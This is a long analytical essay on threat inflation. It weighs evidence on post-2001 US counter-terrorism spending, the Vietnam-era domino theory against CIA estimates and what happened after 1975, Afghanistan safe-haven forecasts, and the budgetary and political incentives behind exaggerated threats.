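Mueller and Stewart reply that al-Qaeda's core was only ever about 100 people. They cite Mitchell Silber, who examined major plots against the West and found just two under the core's command, the shoe bombing and a 2006 plot against airliners, both of which failed. They argue that even under siege, al-Qaeda could have organised something like the 2008 Mumbai shootings, which required few people and little money.

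The files that American forces took from Osama bin Laden's house in 2011 are evidence for both explanations. According to Mueller and Stewart, al-Qaeda's members were mostly dodging drone attacks and complaining about a lack of funds. This suggests that the organisation was feeble, but also that the drones had helped to weaken it. Evidence from before the American invasion of Afghanistan is more useful. A computer seized there in 2001 showed that al-Qaeda had budgeted $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction. The group was therefore far from dangerous with those weapons even while it still had its Afghan bases, although it was plainly dangerous when it came to hijacking planes.

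One can accept that the campaign abroad weakened al-Qaeda and still doubt the value of the extra spending at home. Michael Sheehan, who ran counter-terrorism for the New York police, thought that the most important work since 2001 had relied on capabilities the country already had when the attacks happened. (Whether the campaign abroad also created new enemies is a separate question.)

### Plots that nearly succeeded

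The toll could easily have been higher. In 2006 a group in London planned to blow up airliners bound for the United States with liquid explosives. In December 2009 a Nigerian man working for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight to the United States. CSIS notes that the bomb could have killed 289 other people, which would have raised Mueller and Stewart's total from 16 to 305. The car bomb in Times Square failed to explode. The man who left it had trained with militants in Pakistan, but the authorities did not know about his plot until a T-shirt seller noticed the car.

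Mueller and Stewart answer that the British police had the airliner plotters under surveillance from the beginning, and that the plot was far from ready and probably flawed. They also object to counting the deaths a foiled plot might have caused. Officials and experts said that a 2009 plan to explode four bombs on the New York subway could have killed 200 to 500 people. But in London in July 2005, one group of bombers killed 52 people with four bombs on public transport, and a second group, also with four bombs, killed nobody.

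Neither explanation fits these near misses well. Airport security did not stop the underwear bomber; his device failed, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Screening may have forced him to use a small and unreliable bomb, but that is hard to establish. The death toll would also have been 19 times higher if one bomb had worked, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the attackers were.

### Rare catastrophes and harms beyond deaths

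Critics of comparisons between terrorism and everyday accidents point out that terrorism is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of the harm. According to a dataset from the Cato Institute, where Mueller is a senior fellow, terrorists killed 3,577 people on American soil between 1975 and 2025, 83 per cent of them on 11 September 2001. Justin Fox, a Bloomberg columnist, argued that even 50 years of such data may not be enough to predict the next year.

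Mueller and Stewart reply that deaths from tornadoes also vary up to twentyfold from year to year without preventing sensible analysis. The comparison is unconvincing because no single tornado accounts for most tornado deaths over half a century. Their evidence from failed predictions of catastrophe is stronger. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, which implies a 91 per cent chance of at least one over 11 years.

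The 25 years without a second September 11 are evidence against frequent attacks on that scale, but are quite compatible with rare ones. If such attacks succeeded once a decade on average, a gap of 25 years would have about an 8 per cent chance. If they succeeded once every 50 years, the chance would be about 61 per cent. The gap reflects how often attacks succeed with the defences in place, so it does not show how often they would succeed without them.

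Death counts also omit fear, disruption and lost business, which Mueller and Stewart tried to include in 2018. They estimated that the 2005 London attacks cost $5 billion, of which deaths accounted for only $400 million and lost tourism and trade for most of the rest. Even with these losses included, they calculated that domestic counter-terrorism, which by then cost about $115 billion a year, would have to stop 23 such attacks every year to be worthwhile.

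Mueller and Stewart think fear does less damage than critics suppose. Air travel took more than three years to recover from September 11, and hundreds of people died on the roads because they drove to avoid flying. But Americans took more domestic leisure trips in 2002 than in 2000, and hotels in Orlando were slightly fuller in early 2017 than before the massacre there. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge European studies that found terrorism made people less satisfied with their lives, mainly in places like Northern Ireland where violence was continual. If the spending was meant to reassure people, it did not work very well, since many Americans kept telling pollsters they felt less safe from terrorism than before the attacks.

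### Attacks and deaths up to 2026

The years after 2012 were deadlier. Two brothers killed three people with bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013. CNN's *US Terrorist Attacks Fast Facts* (2026) lists 14 deaths in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 and 49 at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, the worst attack since September 11. On New Year's Day 2025 a man with an Islamic State flag drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14. In March 2026 a gunman killed an army instructor at Old Dominion University in Virginia.

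The death toll since September 2001 varies by source. New America, a Washington research organisation, had counted 45 deaths by December 2015 (The New York Times, *Obama Says of Terrorist Threat*, 2015) and 107 after two decades (The Jerusalem Post, *The autopsy of jihadism in the United States*). The New Orleans and Old Dominion attacks bring this to at least 122. The Cato Institute's dataset, which runs to the end of 2025, has 139 killings by Islamists apart from September 11, but some of these date from before 2001. Kurzman's *Muslim-American Terrorism*, which used different rules, had counted 141 by 2020. These counts imply roughly five or six deaths a year, or about one American in 60 million each year.

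Bergen told the House Homeland Security Committee in 2019 that more than three-quarters of the deaths up to then had come in 2014 or later, when Islamic State was at its height. Mueller and Stewart's total of 16 therefore came from an unusually quiet period. Their prediction that small attacks would barely change the average American's risk has held up, but they underestimated how many people one person with a rifle could kill. Bergen, Hoffman and Tiedemann had judged in *Assessing the Jihadist Terrorist Threat to America and American Interests* (2011) that al-Qaeda and its allies could still kill dozens or even hundreds of Americans. The Orlando gunman did kill dozens, but American intelligence found no sign that he had been in contact with any foreign group.

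CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* (2026) credits this shift to lone attackers to the defences, which made it far harder for a foreign organisation to strike inside the country. That may be right, but most attackers would also be acting alone if foreign organisations had few capable people to send.

### What evidence could separate the two explanations?

Mueller and Stewart note that the United Kingdom spends about half as much on counter-terrorism as the United States in proportion to its size, yet has had the same six deaths a year. But its population is about a fifth as large, so each person's risk was about five times higher. Higher American spending could explain that difference, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of spending. Mueller and Stewart also point out that operatives can enter European countries more easily, while an ocean separates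 them from the United States.

It is more informative to look at how plotting changed while domestic defences stayed roughly constant. CSIS counted 73 attacks and disrupted plots from 2013 to 2019, about ten a year, and 18 from 2020 to the start of 2025, between three and four a year. The authorities disrupted 63 per cent in the earlier period and 56 per cent in the later one, so the number fell because fewer people were plotting, not because the authorities got better at stopping them. The drop followed Islamic State's loss of its last territory in 2019, which deprived it of a cause that attracted recruits and a safe place from which to coach them online. This suggests that the number of attackers depends heavily on what happens to the groups abroad. CSIS says fear of exposure may also have deterred some Americans from plotting.

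Another test is whether people jailed in terrorism-related cases attempt attacks after their release. In 2018 Mueller and Stewart argued that most of them serve short terms, and that none had attempted an attack once free. This was a good argument that prison was not preventing many attacks. The Old Dominion gunman, however, carried out his attack after serving a sentence for trying to aid Islamic State. He is one exception among many released prisoners, but it is no longer true that none has attempted an attack.

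Investigators' records of how they first learned of each plot could show which measures worked. CSIS reports that the FBI learned of many of the plots it disrupted from Muslims who had reported suspicious behaviour. New York's terrorism hotline, by contrast, was receiving tens of thousands of tips a year within a few years of the attacks, and none had led to a terrorism arrest.

The evidence so far suggests that the United States had few capable attackers even before the new defences were in place, and that pressure on al-Qaeda and Islamic State abroad probably left even fewer. We still don't know whether the extra domestic spending prevented a catastrophe, partly because the government did little to find out. After nearly two years of work, a National Research Council committee reported in 2010 that it had found no risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security good enough to support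 the department's decisions. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the airport security agency for having no coherent way to compare the cost and effectiveness of its measures.

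## Did neighbouring countries fall as the domino theory predicted?

After 2001, some American officials overestimated how many enemies were hiding in the United States. During the Cold War, officials made a disputed claim about the consequences of a communist victory. They argued that if communist insurgents won one country in Southeast Asia, the neighbouring countries would fall too. This domino theory was one of the main reasons the United States fought in Vietnam.

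President Eisenhower made the domino image famous in April 1954, when France was losing a war against the communist-led Viet Minh in Indochina (today's Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia). When a reporter asked why the region mattered, Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, mentioned its tin, tungsten and rubber, and the millions of people who might come under communist rule. He then described a row of dominoes in which the fall of the first makes it certain that the last will fall very quickly. He said Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia might follow Indochina. In his view, that would threaten Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, and Japan would have to trade with the communist countries to survive.

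Eisenhower said the last domino in a row was certain to fall, but he introduced his list of countries as a "possible sequence of events", which is a much weaker claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four countries has a 70 per cent chance of falling once the one before it has fallen. The fourth then has only a 24 per cent chance of falling. The last country in a long sequence is almost certain to fall only if every step is very likely.

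### How one defeat could cause another

Insurgents who take over a country can supply camps, weapons and trained men to their comrades in other countries. This works only where the countries share a border and there is already a movement to help, and it usually takes years.

A victory can also embolden movements elsewhere by showing them that an insurgency can beat an American-backed army. This can happen even if those movements are on another continent and get no help from the winners.

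Finally, governments that rely on American protection may see it fail elsewhere and make terms with the other side. Political scientists call this bandwagoning. Its opposite is balancing, in which threatened states arm themselves or look for new allies. An ally thousands of miles away could lose faith within weeks, even if it had no insurgents. How much faith allies lose also depends on what the protector has promised, so each new promise to defend a country makes losing that country more damaging.

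### What American intelligence expected

In March 1964 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, wrote the theory into official policy. According to the *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably come under communist dominance, accommodate to communism, or fall to forces likely to become communist if the United States failed in South Vietnam. The *Pentagon Papers Part V A Vol IID*, a volume of the Defense Department's history of the war, records that President Johnson also endorsed his predecessor John F. Kennedy's belief in the theory.

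The White House asked the CIA to assess the theory only after adopting it. The Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts, replied on 9 June in the CIA's *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (1964). The Board did not expect the other states of the Far East to turn communist in rapid succession, with the possible exception of Cambodia. It thought any further spread would take time, during which much could change to the communists' disadvantage.

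The Board expected "a simultaneous, direct effect on all Far Eastern countries" rather than a shock wave passing from one to the next. It was more concerned about a loss of faith in the United States than about a chain of invasions or revolutions. It thought Thailand would almost certainly move towards neutrality, and Japan would probably restrict the use of American bases a little more. Indonesia would press harder in its campaign to crush Malaysia, and China's success would encourage revolutionaries in other poor countries. The Board called the likely damage to the American position profound, mainly because the United States had promised so publicly and so often to prevent a communist victory.

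Senior officials had the memorandum in time to use it. William Bundy of the State Department added it to the papers for a meeting in the secretary of state's conference room on 15 June, but it had no apparent effect on policy. Not everyone at the CIA agreed with it. In September the agency's director, John McCone, said at a meeting with the president that losing Vietnam would lead to the loss of Southeast Asia.

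Three years later the CIA examined the question at greater length in a 33-page paper. Richard Helms, by then the agency's director, sent it to Johnson in a sealed envelope on 12 September 1967 and promised that no other official would see it. The historian Mark Atwood Lawrence describes its argument in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (2011). The analysts, who drew on the opinions of more than thirty CIA officials, expected a negotiated settlement that would eventually bring the communists to power in South Vietnam, and they expected Laos and Cambodia to follow. But they thought anti-communists were firmly in control in Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia, and would remain so if the United States reassured them. They also expected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay aligned with the United States, and most Western European governments to understand that their own security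 mattered far more to Washington than Vietnam did.

The analysts concluded that the risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated". Lawrence takes them to mean that defeat would do no permanent damage to America's position in the world. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the paper, however, the analysts did foresee permanent damage abroad, as well as dissension at home and instability elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In both accounts, the CIA thought the usual argument overstated the danger.

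The most detailed forecast is the CIA's *Southeast Asia After Vietnam* (1968), a National Intelligence Estimate. The intelligence agencies imagined a settlement that let the communists take over South Vietnam within a year or two, and assessed who could exploit it. The Malayan Communist Party's force was down to fewer than 1,000 men, camped on the Thai side of the border. The Huks, once a communist guerrilla movement in the Philippines, had an armed core of about 150 who lived by murder and extortion. A few hundred Indonesian communists had taken to the hills of Java, and there were about 1,500 insurgents in north-eastern Thailand. The exception was Laos, where communists held about half the country and regular North Vietnamese troops formed the backbone of their forces.

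The agencies judged that communists in every country in the region, except possibly Laos, would need major and direct foreign help to grow much stronger. The agencies worried more that governments would lose hope of resisting Hanoi and Peking and cut their ties to the United States. They could not rule this out, but they expected most leaders to wait and see what the Americans did next.

The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Air Force dissented, arguing that the estimate seriously understated the effect of a communist victory. They expected that Laos and Cambodia would come under communist domination fairly soon, that even Thailand would probably change its relationship with the United States, and that the governments of mainland Southeast Asia would seek an accommodation whatever Washington promised. But even they did not predict communist governments in Malaysia, Indonesia or the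 Philippines.

### What happened after 1975

The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975, and North Vietnamese troops entered Saigon on 30 April. By the end of the year communists also ruled Laos. The table compares the official prediction of March 1964 and the estimate of November 1968 with the outcome.

| Country | National Security Council, 1964 | Intelligence agencies, 1968 | After 1975 |
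|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Communist dominance | Could not resist for long without more American help | Communist |
| Cambodia | Communist dominance | Would accommodate Hanoi, with a complete takeover possible | Communist |
| Thailand | Might hold for a time, under grave pressure | Would resist, but might become neutral | Not communist; American forces left in 1976 |
| Malaysia | Indonesia takes it over | Louder calls for neutrality | Not communist |
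| Indonesia | Likely to become communist | Would keep suppressing its communists | Not communist |
| Philippines | "Shaky" | Little growth in communist subversion | Not communist; American bases stayed until the early 1990s |

The theory's prediction clearly came true only in Laos and Cambodia, where Vietnamese communist forces were already operating. In Laos, North Vietnam's army was the main factor in the outcome. But Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, fell 13 days before Saigon, so the fall of Saigon cannot have caused it, although the general American retreat from Indochina may have contributed.

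The war itself also did much to destroy Cambodia. In 1968 the agencies had described the Khmer Rouge as small bands that were unlikely to threaten the government quickly without considerable support from Hanoi. Then in 1970 a coup removed the country's ruler, Prince Sihanouk. American and South Vietnamese troops invaded, American bombing spread, and North Vietnam helped the Khmer Rouge build an army. Supporters of the domino theory can count Cambodia as a country that fell because insurgents had a base next door, but critics can reply that it fell partly because the United States was fighting so hard to keep South Vietnam from falling.

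Thailand's response fits fairly well with fears about a loss of faith in the United States. In 1975 its government opened relations with China and told the United States to withdraw its forces. A Navy intelligence officer had predicted much the same in 1968, writing in a footnote that the Thais would begin "pragmatic adjustment to the new political realities". But Thailand did not become communist. Its insurgency grew for a few years, then collapsed in the early 1980s after China reduced its support.

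China did so because it wanted Thailand's help against Vietnam. Vietnam had invaded Cambodia in December 1978 to overthrow the Khmer Rouge, and China had attacked Vietnam two months later. The domino theory did not easily account for communist states fighting one another, but American analysts had considered the possibility. In the 1968 estimate, they judged that victory was more likely to push Hanoi away from Peking than towards it, because the Vietnamese had long distrusted China. Thailand ended up balancing against Vietnam, its strongest neighbour, with help from communist China.

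The 1968 estimate looks too optimistic in one case, the Philippines. A new communist guerrilla force, founded in 1969, became a serious threat in the 1980s. Ferdinand Marcos's dictatorship probably contributed more to its growth than events in Vietnam did, and it never came close to taking over the country.

Lawrence argues that events confirmed the CIA's 1967 analysis almost exactly. America's other Asian allies remained loyal, NATO survived, and the revolutions that Vietnam encouraged in the Third World amounted to little in the long run. The last point is the weakest, since left-wing movements took power in Angola and Nicaragua within five years of the fall of Saigon, though it is hard to tell whether Vietnam's example influenced them or they would have won anyway. Lawrence also credits new American military aid with reversing the trend by the mid-1980s, so the damage was limited partly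 by American efforts, which the CIA had made a condition of its forecast.

The strong version of the theory was therefore threat inflation by 1964, because it went well beyond what the government's own analysts believed. Its defenders could still point to McCone, who had seen the same intelligence. A weaker version, in which Laos and Cambodia would fall and Thailand would loosen its ties with Washington, held up well. It would have been a much weaker argument for sending half a million troops. (Why politicians preferred the stronger version is a matter of domestic politics more than of evidence.)

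### Did the war buy time?

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Lee Kuan Yew, the prime minister of Singapore, defended the war by arguing that the rest of Southeast Asia did not fall in 1975 because the Americans had held off the communists in Vietnam for ten years. That delay, they said, gave weak governments time to defeat their insurgents and build up their economies. If so, we can infer little from the outcome after 1975 about what would have happened after a defeat in 1965.

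The region had changed since 1964 and 1965. At that time, according to the 1968 estimate, the communists were winning battle after battle in South Vietnam, China was making rapid progress with modern weapons, and Indonesia's President Sukarno was governing with the support of a powerful communist party and bullying Malaysia. By 1968 Sukarno was out of power, the Indonesian army had bloodily suppressed the communists, and China was in disorder. The Vietnamese communists had also paid what the agencies called a fearful price.

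Only the last of these changes was plainly a result of the American war. China's disorder came from Mao's Cultural Revolution. Indonesia matters most for the argument, because it was the largest country in the region and its communists were the most dangerous outside Vietnam. Crediting the United States would require evidence, such as private papers or records of discussions at the time, that the Indonesian generals turned on the communists because American troops were in Vietnam. American troops landed in March 1965 and the Indonesian army turned on the communists that October, which is compatible with American influence but doesn't establish it.

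Other evidence counts against the claim. The communist insurgencies in Malaya and the Philippines peaked around 1950 and were in decline long before the American troops arrived. In Thailand, Burma and Cambodia, the 1968 estimate found that insurgents had become more active, partly because of the war. The Thai communists' backers had brought forward their plans for a guerrilla campaign in 1965, probably to frighten the Americans with a second front and to discourage the Thais from helping them. The war may therefore have hastened the insurgencies in those countries as well as giving their governments more time.

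The Board's memorandum of June 1964 is also a problem for Rostow and Lee's argument. Its analysts expected most of the region to survive the loss of South Vietnam, and they wrote before the United States had gained the region any time. They may have been too confident, since they could not know that Indonesia's communists would be destroyed the following year. But anyone who says that the war saved the region has to explain why the analysts were wrong in 1964, not just show that the region was safer in 1975.

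Even if the argument is right, it justifies only part of the war. Most of the favourable changes had happened by the end of 1968, but American troops fought on until 1973. Lawrence estimates that a settlement in 1967 or 1968 might have saved more than 25,000 American lives. Rostow and Lee would need to show what the later years added, for example with evidence that Thailand or Malaysia was still close to collapse in 1969. The 1968 estimate suggests otherwise.

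### Afghanistan as a base for attacks on the West

After September 2001, governments feared that losing a country would give a group a safe haven, territory where it could train and plan without interference, and that the group would then attack countries far away. Unlike a chain of falling governments, such an attack had already happened. Al-Qaeda prepared the September 11 attacks while the Taliban sheltered it in Afghanistan.

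The argument faced a new test when the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 and the last American troops left. On 26 October Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a Senate committee about the threat from two groups in Afghanistan, al-Qaeda and Islamic State Khorasan (ISIS-K), the Afghan branch of Islamic State. ISIS-K had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation. Fox News' *Senior Pentagon official confirms ISIS-K could have capability to attack U.S* quotes Kahl as saying that both groups intended to carry out attacks abroad, "including against the United States", but that neither was yet capable of it.

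Kahl thought ISIS-K could become capable in 6 to 12 months, and cited an intelligence assessment that al-Qaeda would need a year or two. According to CBS News' *ISIS-K could be able to launch attacks out of Afghanistan*, Kahl's timetable was the shortest that senior Pentagon officials had given in testimony since the fall of Kabul. In September General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, had spoken of a "real possibility" that one of the groups would rebuild within 6 to 36 months. An official explained that Milley meant the groups' ability to reorganise, not necessarily to attack the United States.

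Kahl's forecast periods ended in October 2022 for ISIS-K and October 2023 for al-Qaeda, and neither group had carried out an attack in the United States by then. But Kahl had forecast a capability, which a group can have without using, or can try to use and fail. Lieutenant General James Mingus, who testified beside him, said the estimates assumed that the United States and its allies would not intervene. The United States did intervene. In July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in Kabul. His presence there supported the fear that the Taliban would shelter the group again, though the strike showed that the shelter was not very safe.

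ISIS-K did later show that it could kill many people far from Afghanistan. In January 2024 suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, and in March gunmen killed more than 140 at a concert hall outside Moscow. American officials attributed both attacks to ISIS-K. The Moscow attack came 29 months after Kahl's testimony, well past his 12 months but within the 36 that Milley had allowed.

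The warning about ISIS-K was therefore right about the direction of the threat, but its timing was probably too early. There is much less support for the warning about al-Qaeda. Zawahiri's house in Kabul is evidence that the group had a refuge, but not that it could repeat September 11.

The attacks in Iran and Russia also do not show that holding a country made them possible, because ISIS-K did not rule Afghanistan. Its enemies, the Taliban, did, and Kahl himself expected them to fight it. He also thought the Taliban would be wary of letting al-Qaeda launch attacks from Afghanistan, because they feared retaliation. The men accused of the Moscow shooting were citizens of Tajikistan, and several had been living in Russia. If they trained in Afghanistan or took orders from planners there, the attack is good evidence for the safe-haven argument. If someone recruited and coached them online,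 it is much weaker evidence, because planners can do that from many countries.

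## Do budgets and politics produce exaggerated threats?

In 1964 the National Security Council made the domino theory official policy before the White House asked the CIA whether it was true. A common explanation for such decisions is that officials gain from alarm, which brings agencies money and helps politicians pass policies they already want.

Benjamin Friedman gives a detailed version of this explanation in his chapter for the Cato Institute. He writes about the United States, and more about the armed forces than the police, but most of his argument applies to both.

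### Who pays and who gains

Friedman argues that the United States is so powerful and so far from its enemies that even a failed war abroad rarely endangers people at home. Most Americans pay for it through slightly higher taxes or public debt, and since the draft ended only volunteers have had to fight. Mueller and Stewart estimated that extra domestic security after 2001 cost $75 billion a year, which is about $240 per American. Someone who spent two weeks studying whether the money was doing any good would have almost no chance of getting her $240 back, so Friedman, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, thinks she will sensibly stay ignorant.

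The benefits go to far fewer people, who would notice losing them. An agency's staff, a company with a contract and a member of Congress with a military base in his district have good reason to learn the subject, hire experts and persuade everyone else. Contractors seldom talk about the danger themselves, because their financial interest is too obvious. They spread their factories over many districts instead, and Friedman believes the local jobs influence legislators far more than campaign donations do.

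The people who gain from exaggerated threats also hold most of the information about them. Friedman points out that even the residents of Waziristan, a mountainous part of Pakistan, would struggle to find out what the terrorists around them are planning. Reporters depend on officials for secrets and for access to war zones, so they tend to be sceptical only when officials disagree and leak against each other. Many analysts at research institutes hope for a government job or a Pentagon contract. Friedman thinks these analysts learn that it is safer for their careers to write about how to fight a danger than to ask whether it is worth fighting, though he doesn't accuse them of lying.

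The table gives the response he expects to a threat, depending on who would pay for the response and who would benefit from it.

| | Costs spread thinly | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Expensive and aggressive | Disputed, and more balanced |
| **Benefits spread thinly** | Indifferent | Weak |

Friedman puts most American security policy in the top left. The Vietnam War moved out of it for young men likely to be drafted and killed. They learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it.

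### Slow to notice, slow to forget

An agency succeeds by becoming good at a particular job, and the people who do that job come to lead it. A new kind of threat may call for different specialists, who would replace the current leaders. Friedman therefore expects agencies to say little about threats that don't suit their existing work. The Drug Enforcement Administration exists, he writes, because the FBI was reluctant to chase drug criminals. But once an agency has built its staff and budget around a threat, it will keep promoting that threat, perhaps more loudly as the danger fades and the budget looks less secure.

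If he is right, the same organisations will miss new threats and raise false alarms about old ones. Critics who say governments notice armed groups too late and critics who say governments exaggerate the threat could then be describing the same habit at different stages of a group's existence.

The FBI's pursuit of American communists fits the later stage. *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (Mueller, 2023) reports that in 1972 the bureau opened 65,000 new files in its search for them. By then the press had largely lost interest, and Mueller knows of few if any cases of spying by domestic communists after the Second World War.

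Al-Qaeda seems to fit both stages. In 2003 Michael Sheehan of the New York police concluded that the group "was simply not very good". He thought officials had underestimated it before September 11 and overestimated it afterwards. According to the journalist Christopher Dickey, whom Mueller and Stewart cite, Sheehan's superiors, Raymond Kelly and David Cohen, were surprised when he told them. They were less inclined to disagree than to worry that support for counter-terrorism might crumble if the public heard his view. They all agreed that Sheehan should keep his estimate to himself for a while. He published it in a book in 2008.

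Officials rarely state such a reason openly, so the episode is good evidence that concern for a programme can lead them to withhold a reassuring estimate from the public. But the account is second-hand and covers only one police department. Kelly and Cohen may have believed that their programme was protecting the city, and that losing support for it would endanger New Yorkers as well as the department's budget. They also withheld a low estimate rather than inventing a high one.

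Sheehan's judgement about the two periods does not prove Friedman's theory either. If September 11 went unusually well for al-Qaeda, as Mueller and Stewart believe, anyone who judged the group by its record would have rated it too low before the attacks and too high afterwards, even with no budget at stake.

After the attacks, more people had a stake in the threat. The journalists Dana Priest and William Arkin calculated that intelligence spending had risen by 250 per cent, without anyone in government seriously trying to find overlap and waste. By 2009 they had counted about 1,074 federal organisations and almost 2,000 companies working on counter-terrorism. The government had created or reorganised at least 263 of the organisations since the attacks. The alarm came before this growth, so the growth cannot have caused it, though it may help to explain why the alarm lasted.

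The National Research Council's 2010 report faulted the Department of Homeland Security's analysis of terrorism risks but judged its models of natural hazards, such as floods and hurricanes, to be near the state of the art. So the department knew how to analyse risk, and it may have had little incentive to find out whether its largest programmes were worthwhile. A more innocent explanation is that terrorism is harder to model. The flood models drew on extensive data, whereas terrorist attacks are much rarer and terrorists change their plans when the defences change. Mueller found no press coverage of the report, which is what Friedman would expect when each taxpayer has so little at stake.

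### Blame for a missed attack

Officials might also exaggerate threats to protect themselves. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller quotes, argued that "the political incentives here work only one way". Nobody can prove a politician wrong for supporting more security, because he can say that the measures worked if no attack follows and that they did not go far enough if one does. A politician who wants to spend less will be blamed for any later attack, and can never be proved right even if none comes.

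Suppose an official expects M units of blame if he misses an attack and F units if he raises a false alarm. If he thinks the chance of an attack is p, he will suffer less blame on average by warning whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If an official would be blamed equally for a missed attack and a false alarm, he should warn when an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack would bring 20 times as much blame, he should warn whenever the chance is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Most of his warnings may then be false even if he estimates the chances correctly.

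He inflates the threat if he makes a 5 per cent chance sound like a probable attack, but not if he tells the public that the chance is 5 per cent. A missed attack may also really do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, in which case his selfish rule is good for everybody. The rule produces too many warnings when the ratio of blame between the two errors is higher than the ratio of harm.

Rosenberg agrees that understating a threat usually hurts politicians more than overstating it. She gives one exception, from a 2012 debate in which Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the country's biggest geopolitical threat. Romney's claim hurt him politically, but she adds that part of the criticism was that he seemed to underestimate terrorism.

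Mueller doubts that voters punish officials for attacks. George W. Bush's approval ratings rose sharply after September 11, and Mueller can think of nobody who lost a job over the attacks in San Bernardino, Orlando, Paris or Berlin. When terrorists destroyed an Air India flight in 1985, they killed 280 Canadians, about the same share of the population as America lost on September 11. Canada did not invade another country or declare a war on terror. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, told people worried about terrorism to "get a life", and voters re-elected him two years later.

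Bush's ratings are the best of this evidence because he had been president for nearly eight months when the attacks came. But most of the other leaders had spent heavily on security before they were attacked, which may be why they escaped blame. A better test would be a case where a leader cut security against official advice and then suffered an attack.

Officials may act on fear of blame even if they overestimate how much blame they would face. The historian Carter Malkasian writes that American decision-makers kept troops in Afghanistan partly because they thought another attack would be politically fatal. Obama often reminded his staff that falls in bathtubs killed more Americans than terrorists did. His advisers fought to keep him from pressing the point in public because they feared he would seem insensitive to people's anxieties.

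### Policies chosen in advance

In Kaufmann's account of the Iraq war, the Bush administration selected intelligence for its political usefulness. On this view, leaders settle on a policy and then look for a threat that will sell it, whether or not anyone's budget is at stake. Friedman similarly argues that power in Washington is divided among so many committees and agencies that a president can seldom do anything new without a sense of crisis. Most attempts to create one fail, he says, and the usual response is to issue stronger warnings.

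Rosenberg has found officials saying this in private. When public support for the Iraq war and the wider war on terror was falling, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". In 1947 Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised President Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people" if he wanted money for Greece and Turkey. Both remarks are strong evidence of salesmanship, but not evidence that the speakers thought the danger was small, because people can try to frighten others about something they fear themselves.

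Truman got his money, but his opponents then used his argument against him. Republicans asked why he was doing so little for the Chinese Nationalists in their civil war if communism was a danger everywhere. In 1948 he approved aid that he had compared to pouring money down a rat hole. The Nationalists lost the following year, and the Republicans' charge that Truman had "lost" China weighed on President Johnson when he decided to stay in Vietnam. Politicians had seen a president blamed for losing a country after he called it vital to resist communism everywhere, which helps to explain why they preferred the strong version of the domino theory to the CIA's milder one.

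Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat*, examined public opinion after September 11, before the invasion of Iraq and during the rise of Islamic State, and concluded that leaders cannot manipulate the public very much on such prominent issues. If so, leaders' speeches explain less of the public's fear than critics of the Iraq war such as Kaufmann would suppose. But a president often needs votes in Congress more than a change in public opinion, and Bush won bipartisan support there for the war.

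### Honest mistakes

Friedman thinks nations misjudge threats mainly because people deliberately mislead them. He suspects that scholars blame misperception too readily because that explanation makes the experts who can correct leaders important and avoids accusing leaders of dishonesty.

It is hard to believe that budgets and politics produced the alarm in the months after September 11. The journalist Jane Mayer found that practically everyone in American intelligence expected a second, even more devastating wave of attacks. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, recalled that he and every security expert he knew had expected dozens of attacks over many years. They had just watched 19 men do something almost nobody had foreseen, and they had little idea what else they had missed. Mueller and Stewart call the alarm understandable, though they fault the experts for not considering that the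 attacks might have been an aberration.

Sincerity is a weaker defence later on, because interests can affect what people sincerely believe. Glenn Carle spent 23 years at the CIA and rose to a senior post on transnational threats. He describes colleagues who ardently believed in their analysis and rejected reports because they contradicted it. He writes that anyone was free to object at meetings, but that those who did were told it would do their careers no good. Carle is a critic recalling his own disputes, so his memoir may be unfair to his opponents. If he is right, though, an agency can exaggerate a threat for years without anyone in it lying.

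### Public fear

John Mueller has changed his explanation for threat inflation. In the subtitle of his 2006 book *Overblown*, he blamed politicians and a "terrorism industry." By 2012, he and Stewart thought that officials and the media were mostly responding to public fear and making it worse, rather than creating it.

The polls give them some support. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem was zero the day before September 11 and 46 per cent the day after, and people did not need officials to tell them what had happened. The share worried that they or a relative might become a victim rose to about 60 per cent, then fell to about 40 per cent by the end of 2001. It was still near that level in 2021, although officials had long stopped predicting a large and imminent attack. If official warnings had sustained the fear, it should have faded with them.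 Worry did fade after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. Mueller thinks the difference is that the bomber was an American with no foreign enemy behind him.

Cato Unbound's *Fear Is the Health of the State* (2018) describes a scare with no industry behind it. In the summer of 2001, Americans panicked about shark attacks while officials tried to calm them, and the officials eventually banned shark feeding. So people can greatly exaggerate a danger even when no one's budget depends on it, though this one case is little evidence of what happens when a budget does.

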